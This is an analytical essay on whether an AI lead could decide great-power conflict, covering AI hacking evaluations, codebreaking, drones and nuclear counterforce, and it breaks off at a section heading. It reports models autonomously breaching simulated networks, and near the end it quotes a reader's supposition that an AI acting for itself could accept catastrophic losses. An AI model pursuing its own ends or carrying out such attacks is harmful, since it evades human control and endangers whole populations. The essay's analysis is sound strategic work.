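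Chinese factories installed about 295,000 new industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. China also makes more than 80 percent of the world's commercial drones. Ukraine, a much smaller economy than either, produces hundreds of thousands of drones a month, partly with Chinese components. The US Army has started a programme, SkyFoundry, that aims to produce and buy millions of drones within two or three years. If it succeeds, American industry will seem much less of an obstacle to turning better AI into military strength.

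Robot production would have to grow far faster to meet Aschenbrenner's timetable. At the doubling time of about three years that Epoch AI reports, a thousandfold increase would take 30 years. If better AI cut the doubling time to six months, it would still take five years, longer than any lead in AI that now seems likely. A country could convert existing factories faster than it could build new ones, as America did in the Second World War. Even so, Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in 1941 and did not reach one aircraft an hour until 1944. America could also draw on the world's largest car industry, and the nearest equivalent for drones today is in China.

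The race for better AI can even slow the production of weapons. Blue Water Autonomy, an American company that builds unmanned ships, told Steckler that shipbuilders compete with data centres for engines, because Caterpillar makes the same engines for ships and for the centres' backup generators.

Weapons made entirely of software avoid most of these delays, although Steckler notes that armed forces still have to integrate them. A state with a few months' lead could therefore use it in a cyberattack much sooner than in a conventional war.

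## Whether cyber operations could be decisive

A state with a better hacking model can run thousands of copies on chips it already owns and start attacking within days. AI's hacking ability also improved faster in 2026 than evaluators expected.

### How good AI became at hacking in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack on a small, weakly defended network called The Last Ones. The institute then spent five months building a much harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy contained no weak path for models to find. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every run they completed. The table adds earlier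 results from *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial controls) | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
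| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, a setup error gave the models a head start, and no security team was watching the network. The missing safeguards hardly matter here, because a state using its own model would switch them off too. The setup error makes it hard to know how often the models would have succeeded without it.

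The test's most important limitation is that it had no security team. If a team had a 10 percent chance of noticing the intruder in any given hour, an attack lasting 15.4 hours would escape notice about 20 percent of the time, and one lasting 5.3 hours about 57 percent of the time. Faster models would therefore be harder to catch. But people monitor a peer state's most important networks, and the test can't show how well the models would do against monitored networks.

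The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, with less dramatic results. According to its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 to 17 percent of each group. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, the group above hard. Astra's scores are a large improvement, but they don't suggest that the best-protected systems are now easy targets.

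Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that the institute estimates the length of attack a model can reliably carry out alone doubles roughly every five months. At that rate, a country eight months ahead would have models that could carry out attacks about three times as long as its rival's models could. The tests of Kimi K3 suggest that China is behind at hacking.

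### Codebreaking

AI has also helped improve attacks on the mathematics that protects data. RSA, a common way of encrypting and signing data, is secure only while nobody can split a very large number into its two prime factors. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human cryptographers, had found two ways to make 1,024-bit RSA keys easier to attack. One makes it easier to forge a signature, which could let an attacker pass off a message or a program as someone else's. The other makes the keys easier to factor.

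Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. The American standards agency told the government to stop signing with 1,024-bit keys after 2013, so the cheaper attack mainly threatens old equipment that nobody has updated.

A secret way to break current encryption would be worth far more. On 2 December, American security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, add that Anthropic had just published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the basis of many newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic expects no practical consequences for today's systems. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as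 government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

If one state did break current encryption, the advantage could outlast its lead in AI, because replacing encryption is slow. A June executive order gives American agencies until 2035 to finish moving to quantum-resistant methods. A rival that didn't know about the break would have less reason to hurry. The attacker could also read messages it had recorded years earlier, and the National Security Agency believes adversaries are already storing encrypted data for this purpose.

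Reading a rival's messages is not enough to defeat it. Britain read much of Germany's Enigma traffic from 1940, and the Allies still needed five years and enormous armies to win.

### How a lead of months might be enough

Suppose the United States had a model that could break into almost any network connected to the internet, and China was eight months from having one as good. American agencies could use it against thousands of Chinese targets at once, including missile manufacturers, railways, power companies and banks. Breaking into 10,000 networks like Zero Energy, at $168 each, would cost about $1.7 million. If real networks cost 100 times as much, the total would be about $170 million, roughly the price of two fighter jets.

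The intruders could then stay hidden until a crisis. China has already done something like this without such advanced AI. In February 2024, American agencies announced that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had entered American energy, water, transport and communications networks, and kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a war. Fixing the flaw that let an intruder in may not remove the intruder, so China might catch up in AI and still have American intruders in its networks.

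If America then shut down all these networks on the same morning, China would have to repair them while fighting a war. But an attacker who wants to leave a rival helpless needs nearly every attack to work. Suppose China could keep fighting unless 20 separate systems failed together. If each attack had a 90 percent chance of success and the attacks were independent, all 20 would succeed only 12 percent of the time. Even if each had a 99 percent chance, at least one would fail 18 percent of the time. A state that only wanted to cause disruption could accept a few failures.

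### Defenders have AI too

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). The AI Security Institute spent two weeks using AI models to look for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

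Shared software also creates a dilemma for the leading state. American and Chinese organisations both use Linux. If America's AI finds a serious flaw in it, America can tell the developers, who will release a fix that protects China too. Or it can keep the flaw secret to use against China, but that leaves its own hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it. The dilemma gets worse as America's lead gets shorter, because China's models are then more likely to find the same flaw soon. The dilemma does not arise for software that only China uses.

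Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find, and Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that they can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon started from security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical while defenders' are political. An attacker may not care if its AI agent crashes a server, but a hospital's managers have to, so they will want to test every change. Some old machines may have no fix at all.

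The evidence on whether attackers or defenders are gaining from AI changed during the autumn. In September, and again in early November, British officials saw record numbers of patches but no matching rise in attacks. By 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and many attackers were using cheap open models. So far, AI has made it easier to attack organisations that neglect basic security, and attackers do not need a lead in AI to do this.

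A peer state's armed forces are probably better protected than the average victim, but large organisations usually have some neglected computers. During safety tests last summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems, mostly through basic methods such as reusing exposed credentials. Some real networks may therefore be easier to enter than Zero Energy.

Attackers can lose access after they gain it. If defenders found and removed 10 percent of an attacker's remaining footholds each month, 43 percent would be left after eight months. The losses could come faster, because a defender who finds one intruder knows what to look for elsewhere. But Volt Typhoon's five years of access show that intruders can also stay a long time when nobody is looking hard for them.

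### What cyberattacks have achieved so far

Weisiger thinks AGI is most likely to far outperform people in cyberattacks, but he doubts that it could leave an enemy defenceless. One reason is that some critical systems are air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks, and he thinks even AGI would have no reliable way to reach them.

Stuxnet is the best-documented state cyberattack. The United States and Israel reportedly began the operation around 2006 to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Their software made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, mostly in late 2009 and early 2010. A Belarusian security company discovered the software in June 2010, after it had spread to computers elsewhere.

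The journalist David Sanger reported in 2012 that American officials thought the Stuxnet operation had delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years, though some experts thought the delay was shorter because enrichment soon recovered. Iran continued to enrich uranium, and accepted limits on enrichment in 2013 after severe sanctions on its oil and banks.

Weisiger's point is a little too strong if he means that attackers can't cross an air gap, because Stuxnet crossed one. But the attackers needed years of preparation, detailed knowledge of the plant's equipment and, according to Dutch journalists, an agent who could get inside. AI could have written the software much faster, but recruiting the agent would still have taken time. A lead of a few months is therefore much less useful against isolated systems than against those connected to the internet.

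Research on larger numbers of attacks also finds little coercion. *Cyber Strategy* (2018) studied 192 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that only about one in 20 led to a visible concession. *Invisible Digital Front* (2019) compared more than 1,800 cyberattacks with the fighting in eastern Ukraine and found that the attacks had no clear effect on it. Weisiger adds that no cyberattack has generally disabled a society, even in the full-scale war in Ukraine, where Russia has had every reason to try.

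These studies don't settle what a much better attacker could do. None of the attackers had a large lead in AI, and most of the operations were attempts at spying or harassment, which a government would not expect to force a surrender. Some concessions may also have stayed secret.

Lennart Maschmeyer's explanation for the poor record suggests what AI might change. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), he argues that attackers want speed, intense effects and control over what happens, but that improving one usually makes the others worse. Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine in 2017 had intense effects but escaped control, causing about $10 billion of damage around the world, including to Russian companies. An attack on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 was better controlled but much milder. About 225,000 customers lost electricity for a few hours, until engineers went to the substations and restored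 it by hand.

AI could ease this trade-off. Thousands of agents could carefully study thousands of networks at the same time, so an attack could be both fast and careful. That would make cyberattacks more destructive than they have been, so the past record should not be treated as a limit. But engineers could still go to substations to restore power, and AI would not make governments more willing to submit, since a state can usually expect to repair its computers and may prefer a few weeks of disruption to giving in.

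### What a cyber lead could do against a peer

Spying is the most likely benefit of a cyber lead. It doesn't require every attack to succeed or the attacker to reveal itself. A state that knew its rival's war plans, weapon designs and negotiating positions would bargain and fight better. It could also steal research, though the leader in AI might gain less from this than the follower.

Disruption is plausible too, at least for days or weeks. If the leading state attacked payment systems, ports and power companies together, it might do more damage than any cyberattack so far. It could also delay particular projects, as Stuxnet did, and a rival's AI laboratories would be an obvious target. But pimpale's standard requires keeping a rival from ever catching up. To do that, the leading state would have to succeed repeatedly against a victim that knew it was under attack and could rebuild its most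 important systems on isolated networks.

To control a peer, the leading state would also have to use the disruption to destroy or capture the rival's forces before the rival recovered. That would take aircraft, missiles and drones, which are slow to build. It would also have to stop the rival from retaliating, either through networks the rival had already entered or with nuclear weapons, whose command systems are among the hardest targets.

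A cyber lead could still decide a smaller conflict. If China invaded Taiwan, a week of chaos in American ports and military logistics might allow Chinese troops to establish themselves before American reinforcements came. Similar disruption in Chinese ports might stop the invasion. Either result would change the balance of power in Asia, but China and the United States would each still have a government, an army and nuclear weapons that the other could not control.

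## Whether AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

Even if a state won every cyber battle and grew ten times richer than its rival, the rival could still destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. Anyone who expects AI to let one great power dominate another therefore has to explain what happens to those weapons. The stronger state could try to destroy them all before launch, block the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

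Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would let a state overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. According to *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025), he expects it to find hidden weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disagrees in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He argues that mutual vulnerability is extremely hard to escape, even with AGI, because a threatened state has many ways to preserve its ability to retaliate.

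The blogger Govind Pimpale makes the most detailed case against Fearon in two 2026 analyses, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* and a shorter version that followed on 25 June, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026). His scenario is set between 2032 and 2038, with either the United States or China well ahead in AI. The leader's AI can do most office work and programming but need not be superintelligent. Pimpale argues that it could make satellites, interceptors and other hardware cheap enough to build in huge numbers. He asks whether a disarming strike would be technically feasible, and does not predict that anyone will attempt one.

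His timetable for AI already looks slow. He expected that in the early 2030s AI would complete software tasks lasting several days, and the best models are already close to that. But his scenario also requires a large lead and a lot of new hardware, which may take as long as he thought.

### What an attacker would have to destroy

The Washington Times (2026) reports that the United States has about 3,700 warheads, about 1,700 of them deployed. *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) puts Russia's total at about 4,400. Pimpale cites a Pentagon estimate that China had 600 warheads in 2025, up from a little over 200 in 2020, and a forecast that it will have 1,000 by 2030. The figures for Russian launchers below come from the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026). The figures for Chinese launchers are the roughest.

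| | United States | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 3,700 | 4,400 | 600 |
| Long-range missiles in silos | 400 | 126 | over 100, with silos for many more |
| Long-range missiles on mobile launchers | none | 198 | roughly 100 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 13 | 6 |

All three countries also have bombers. In an older estimate by Kristensen and colleagues, submarines carried about 970 of America's 1,770 deployed warheads, so an attacker that destroyed every American silo and bomber would still face most of those warheads.

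Many of these weapons are easy to find in peacetime. Silos don't move, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, and many submarines are in port. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would have the best chance then, because only the submarines at sea would be hidden. The United States normally has eight or nine at sea. In a crisis, more submarines would sail and the launchers would scatter, so the attacker would have much more to find.

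### Why 99 percent is not enough

Suppose a country has 200 nuclear weapons and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. If each attack succeeds or fails independently, the chance of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | less than one in a billion |
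| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

In reality, weapons on the same submarine would survive or sink together, so the attacks would not be independent. If the 200 weapons were spread evenly across ten submarines and the attacker had a 99 percent chance of sinking each one, it would have about a 90 percent chance of sinking all ten. The average number of surviving weapons would still be two, but there would be about a one-in-ten chance that at least 20 survived.

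A flaw in shared software could be worse. A targeting system might normally destroy each weapon 99.9 percent of the time, but there might be a 5 percent chance that the defender has found a way to fool it, in which case half the weapons would survive. That possibility lowers the chance of destroying every weapon only from 82 to 78 percent, but it creates a one-in-20 chance that about 100 weapons survive. An attacker could check the 99.9 percent figure by practising on its own submarines and launchers, but it would have no good way to check the 5 percent figure, which depends on tricks that its rival has kept secret.

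### Finding every weapon

Silos are easy to find, but the attacker has to hit them before the missiles leave. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia. A missile from a submarine near the coast could reach even inland targets in under ten, and Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 to assess the attack and order a response. All three countries allow themselves to launch on warning, before the first warhead lands, but they have good reason to hesitate. In 1980 President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard in the middle of the night that hundreds of missiles were coming. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned it was a false alarm.

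The attacker also needs enough warheads. When Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American first strike on Russia in 2006, they assigned 2,890 warheads to 799 targets. The United States deploys far fewer warheads today. Fewer would be needed if they were more accurate, and the United States could also deploy more from its reserve, now that the treaty limiting American and Russian forces has expired. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, estimates that both countries could add hundreds of weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. But Russia would probably notice an American buildup and start its own.

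AI would probably help an attacker most in finding mobile launchers. Radar satellites can already detect a moving truck, and the United States plans to launch the first satellites of a continuous tracking network in 2028. AI could search the images much faster than human analysts. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, accept that this could greatly reduce the area an attacker would have to search and bombard. But they point out that the defender could respond with decoys, netting over roads and faster driving, none of which needs advanced AI.

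Pimpale agrees that Russia or China could cover remote roads with metal mesh and fabric within months, but he answers that satellites could detect engine exhaust leaking through the covers. The defender could then seal the tunnels or install electric power, but either would be expensive and would produce something like the fixed shelters that mobile launchers were supposed to make unnecessary. He is right that this would be an expensive failure of the defender's original plan. Still, missiles that survived in these tunnels could retaliate just as well as missiles that survived on ordinary roads.

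Submarines at sea are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided underwater. Pimpale expects an attacker to combine several methods, each with its own weakness:

| Method | What AI could add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater microphones | Picking out faint sounds | The ocean is noisy |
| Radar satellites | Recognising wakes on the surface | Deep, slow submarines leave little wake |
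| Laser satellites | Combining many weak readings | They reach about 200 metres down and cannot see through cloud or ice |
| Magnetic sensors | Coordinating many sensors on drones | Range of a few kilometres at best |
| Underwater drones | Following a submarine without a human pilot | Limited power, and the other navy may find them |

Pimpale thinks a country with a sufficient lead in AI could build such a system in two to four years. Submarines have lost their cover before. For parts of the Cold War, the United States tracked Soviet submarines very well, partly because they had to pass through a gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain where the US Navy had laid microphones. It probably lost this ability as Russian submarines got quieter. Tom Stefanick, whose research both Pimpale and Winter-Levy cite, expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. Pimpale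 replies that AI could put one side many years ahead of the other, so a forecast based on normal competition might not hold.

The side hiding its submarines can use new technology too. It could build drones that sound like submarines, or play submarine recordings through underwater speakers. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that, if the oceans became transparent, countries could move their submarines into large lakes such as Superior and Baikal, where enemy navies could not follow.

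### What better computers cannot settle

An attacker would have to combine readings from thousands of sensors and decide which ones came from the same submarine or truck, a task called sensor fusion. Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, argues in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that the version needed for a disarming strike may be impossible to solve, however good the AI. The number of possible combinations grows explosively with the number of objects. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match up the sightings. With 20 objects, the number has 37 digits.

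A computer doesn't have to check every combination, though, and shortcuts often work well. Better sensors can also rule out many matches from the start. Geist's argument is therefore weak evidence that AI could not find most of a rival's weapons, but a much stronger reason to doubt that an attacker could be sure of finding them all, especially if the defender used decoys to make the problem as hard as possible. Winter-Levy says he isn't sure he would go as far as Geist.

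Fearon objects that thousands of steps would have to go right within a short time, and that nobody could test the whole attack beforehand. This objection applies however much computing power the attacker has. An AI might put the chance of success at 99.9 percent, but leaders would have no record of similar attacks to check that figure against. Pimpale concedes that coordination is a major uncertainty, but thinks AI could help with planning and secrecy. That is plausible, but leaders would still be unable to test the whole attack in advance.

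### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers

On 1 June 2025, after about 18 months of planning, Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country in trucks. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had used 117 drones and hit 41 aircraft, but American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten. *Russia's arsenal of medium-range ballistic missiles Oreshnik is beginning to look significant* (Kyrychevskyi) reports that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists now counts only 45 Russian Tu-95MS bombers, and links this partly to the attack.

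The operation supports part of Aschenbrenner's argument. Cheap drones destroyed aircraft that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russian security failed to notice months of preparation inside Russia. Drones might do the same to a mobile launcher parked in the open. But a small explosive charge cannot break through the lid of a missile silo, and an aerial drone cannot reach a submerged submarine. Even if Ukraine had destroyed every Russian bomber, Russia would still have had silos, mobile launchers and submarines able to carry about 2,000 warheads.

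Ukraine also didn't need to hit every target, since destroying ten aircraft achieved a great deal. A disarming strike might fail disastrously if ten missiles survived. Aschenbrenner's drones would have to attack hundreds of protected targets at about the same time, including some that no current drone could damage.

Smuggling can also help the side that wants to retaliate. Winter-Levy and Fearon both note that a country whose missiles no longer worked might hide small nuclear weapons near an enemy's cities. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI would detect every such attempt, remarking that this "would really be something."

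### Stopping the order to launch

An attacker that could not find every weapon might still stop the defender from using the ones that survived. Before a country can launch on warning, its sensors must detect the attack, its leaders must understand the warning and make a decision, and their order must reach the crews. Pimpale thinks an attacker could gain valuable time by disrupting any of these steps.

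AI would help most with hacking. It could look for flaws in warning systems and identify former employees who might betray those systems. An attacker could also try to kill the rival's leaders. Pimpale guesses that this would delay retaliation by about ten minutes while authority passed to someone else, and notes that it would remove the people who could surrender.

Nuclear command networks are among the best protected in the world. Lalwani says the American network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries' command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. Fearon suggests isolating the computers more thoroughly from outside networks and checking orders against printed tables of random codes. Pimpale responds that Stuxnet reached computers that were isolated from outside networks. But an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has only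 one attempt, whereas Stuxnet's operators could accept partial success and try again.

Winter-Levy adds that an attacker could not safely test its software on the real network, because the defender might discover the intrusion and think a nuclear attack was about to start. The attacker would have to practise on a model, which would be only as accurate as its knowledge of the real network, one of its rival's most closely guarded secrets. Such an attack could get easier if countries put more AI into their command systems. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, says there is growing uncertainty about how far they are doing so.

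Cutting communications would also work only temporarily. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister telling the commander what to do if Britain has been destroyed. Russia's Perimeter system can pass launch authority to officers in a bunker if the leadership is dead, though accounts differ on how automatic it is. Goldstein and Salib suggest that threatened countries might go further and build systems that launch unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. These systems would be very dangerous because an ordinary technical fault could trigger a launch, as would an attacker that cut the country's communications to prevent one.

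*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that AI will weaken deterrence and that most nuclear states will lose their power, but it concludes that attacking the command system might gain only a few minutes or hours. The attacker would still have to find the remaining weapons in that time or shoot down their missiles.

### Shooting down what is left

The United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of hitting a warhead. If the United States fired four at every warhead, it would stop each one about 96 percent of the time, assuming that the shots were independent. The 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. One of Russia's newer submarines can carry up to 96 warheads, with up to six on each of its 16 missiles.

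Pimpale thinks AI could make missile interceptors much cheaper. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from about $70 million to $3 million, and each one to carry many small vehicles that can hit separate warheads. He also proposes putting 100,000 interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. He estimates these would cost $10 billion to build and another $10 billion to launch.

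Both figures assume large savings. The same network would cost roughly $250 billion to $310 billion at the present launch price of about $1,600 per kilogram and the American government's 1988 estimate of interceptor costs, adjusted for inflation. Satellites in such low orbits also need replacing every few years, at further cost. Winter-Levy mentions an estimate of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

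Cheap interceptors may not be enough, because most of those in orbit are over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. By Pimpale's own calculation, a defender would need 10,000 of them for each missile that a rival launches in quick succession from the same place. At that ratio, 100,000 interceptors could stop only ten of a Russian submarine's 16 missiles. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a much lower figure, 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, but says a faster modern missile would require many times more.

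In his June article, Pimpale argues that AI could make missile defence cheaper than missiles. He imagines a $1 million missile against an interceptor that now costs $10 million and might one day cost $100,000. This works only if one interceptor can stop one missile. With 10,000 orbiting interceptors needed for each extra missile, at about $200,000 apiece including launch, stopping it would cost $2 billion, enough for the retaliating country to build 2,000 missiles at the price in Pimpale's example. Ground-based interceptors avoid this problem, but they have to tell real warheads from decoys, which are cheap to make. Pimpale suggests telling them apart with lasers in orbit, since a laser pulse would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead.

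His most persuasive point is that missile defence would only have to stop the warheads that survived a first strike. Suppose a surprise strike destroyed 99 percent of China's 600 warheads, and the defences then stopped 99 percent of the remaining six. On average 0.06 warheads would get through, and the chance that none did would be about 94 percent. If the strike instead destroyed 95 percent and the defences stopped 90 percent of the rest, an average of three would get through.

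This calculation also assumes that the two layers fail independently. In Pimpale's plan, both depend heavily on satellites, so a country that blinded or deceived the satellites might save more of its missiles and also protect them in flight. He suggests attacking during a solar flare, which would confuse the victim's warning systems, but he admits that the flare would also interfere with the attacker's missile defences.

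A country could also deliver a nuclear weapon without a ballistic missile. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone meant to attack coastal cities. Pimpale thinks sonar could detect it and ordinary torpedoes could stop it. But he accepts Russia's claim that it can travel at 100 knots, which is faster than most torpedoes, so stopping it might be harder than he suggests. As a last resort, a country could threaten to spread radioactive fallout around the world by exploding bombs on its own territory. Pimpale considers this deterrent workable but politically toxic.

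### Whether the defender could keep up

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build everything once its lead in AI was large enough. If China stayed eight months behind the United States, it would have AI as good as the system America started with long before America finished the satellites and interceptors. It could use that AI to design decoys, protect its networks and build more missiles. The United States would also have better AI by then, and Pimpale thinks the leader could always respond faster. But the leader would have to respond with new satellites, which he estimates would take at least a year or two, while the defender could put up nets and decoys in months.

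The attacker also has to choose between surprise and missile defence. Pimpale thinks a surprise attack would be the easiest to carry out and says missile defence makes the whole plan viable, but he admits that nobody could disguise a vast network of interceptors. Building one would give the rival years of warning, but without it the attacker would have to destroy almost all of its rival's nuclear weapons in the first strike.

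Secret progress in finding weapons is easier to imagine. Winter-Levy worries that AI might suddenly get much better at interpreting data the United States already collects, with no visible change to alert China or Russia. Pimpale suggests that a country could also hide radar receivers in communications satellites such as Starlink. Defenders might then keep trusting hiding places that no longer worked. Winter-Levy thinks such periods of vulnerability could occur if AI advanced faster than states adapted. Both he and Lalwani say that a very rapid intelligence explosion could change their conclusions.

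*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, because China has its own AI industry and could keep improving its forces. Russia, by contrast, has almost no ability to compete in AI, so the essay predicts that its economy and armed forces will become obsolete, perhaps followed by a political collapse like the Soviet Union's. Countries with small arsenals are the most vulnerable, according to the essay.

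The conclusion about China seems right as long as the gap in AI is short, but the one about Russia relies too much on economic decline. Winter-Levy points out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output, yet have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A weak economy would end Russia's deterrent only if Russia could no longer maintain its submarines and missiles.

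### Whether doubt about retaliation would be enough

Pimpale thinks that if a state ahead in AI openly built forces that could disarm its rival, the rival might give in without a war. The rival's leaders would have to believe both that their retaliation would fail and that the other state was willing to strike.

Fearon explains why overcoming a nuclear deterrent is harder than winning a conventional war. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side can usually throw the weaker one. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, and a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. If American leaders were 95 percent sure that they could prevent any Chinese retaliation, they would still face a one-in-20 chance of losing cities if they attacked. They might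 accept that risk to save the United States, but it is hard to imagine them accepting it to change China's government, whose leaders would be fighting for survival.

History also suggests that nuclear threats are a clumsy means of coercion. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when only the United States had atomic bombs. The blockade shows that a rival without a nuclear deterrent may still take serious risks. But the United States had few bombs at the time, so a much stronger advantage might still be useful.

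A state might win smaller disputes if its rival merely doubted its own deterrent. If Chinese leaders feared that theirs had become unreliable, they might back down over a reef in the South China Sea to avoid a war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a scenario in which the state leading in AI extracts many such concessions, each too small to justify nuclear war, until its rival can no longer resist. But the essay acknowledges that nobody can predict which demand will provoke a violent response. Goldstein and Salib expect the losing side in an AI race to lose much of its influence abroad but keep the ability to defend its own territory. That would be a serious defeat, but well short of the complete domination that Bostrom has in mind.

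### How much damage an attacker would accept

According to Winter-Levy, experts disagree about whether a partly successful first strike would be worth anything. Some argue that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. Others argue that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, so a state should try to limit the damage even if it can't prevent it all.

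The second view matters most in a crisis. In peacetime, leaders would compare an attack with doing nothing, and the prospect of losing even one city would make attacking look absurd. If they thought a nuclear war was about to start anyway, they would compare losing two cities with losing 20. AI that could destroy most of an enemy's weapons might therefore tempt them to strike first, even though the enemy could still retaliate. Fearon also thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely to cause a first strike than a calm decision to disarm a rival.

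Pimpale thinks more accurate weapons would make leaders less reluctant to strike. A 1986 study estimated that fallout from attacks on American silos with powerful warheads could kill between 2.2 and 14.9 million people. If missiles typically landed within 10 or 15 metres of their targets, warheads of 0.3 kilotons might be enough to destroy the silos, and Pimpale estimates that deaths in a whole attack could fall to tens of thousands. But a small warhead that narrowly missed might leave a silo working where a large one would have destroyed it, so an attacker might have to choose between killing fewer civilians and being more certain of destroying the silos.

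Some attackers might care less about retaliation. A reader of *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* comments that an AI acting for itself could accept losing 99 percent of its side, since copies could rebuild from backups. The author replies that states that value their citizens need a much greater advantage before attacking, and thinks a democracy would want to be almost certain of avoiding a catastrophic response.

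Lalwani asks what an American president would do if officials said that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and then order an attack with hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons based on that belief.

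## What rivals would do before a lead became decisive

A country that saw its rival approaching a decisive strategic advantage would have strong reasons to act while it still could. It might sabotage the rival's AI project, attack it openly, or threaten an attack to gain bargaining power. This is a problem for the argument that the United States should race for dominance, because the stronger the case that winning would bring dominance, the more reason China has to stop the United States before it wins.

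A bargain would be hard to reach even if both sides wanted to avoid war. Suppose that today China could get 50 percent of what the two countries dispute, but only 10 percent once America was dominant. America could promise to keep giving it 40 percent, but nobody could hold a dominant America to that promise. Fearon identified this kind of problem in 1995 as one reason rational states go to war.

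### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

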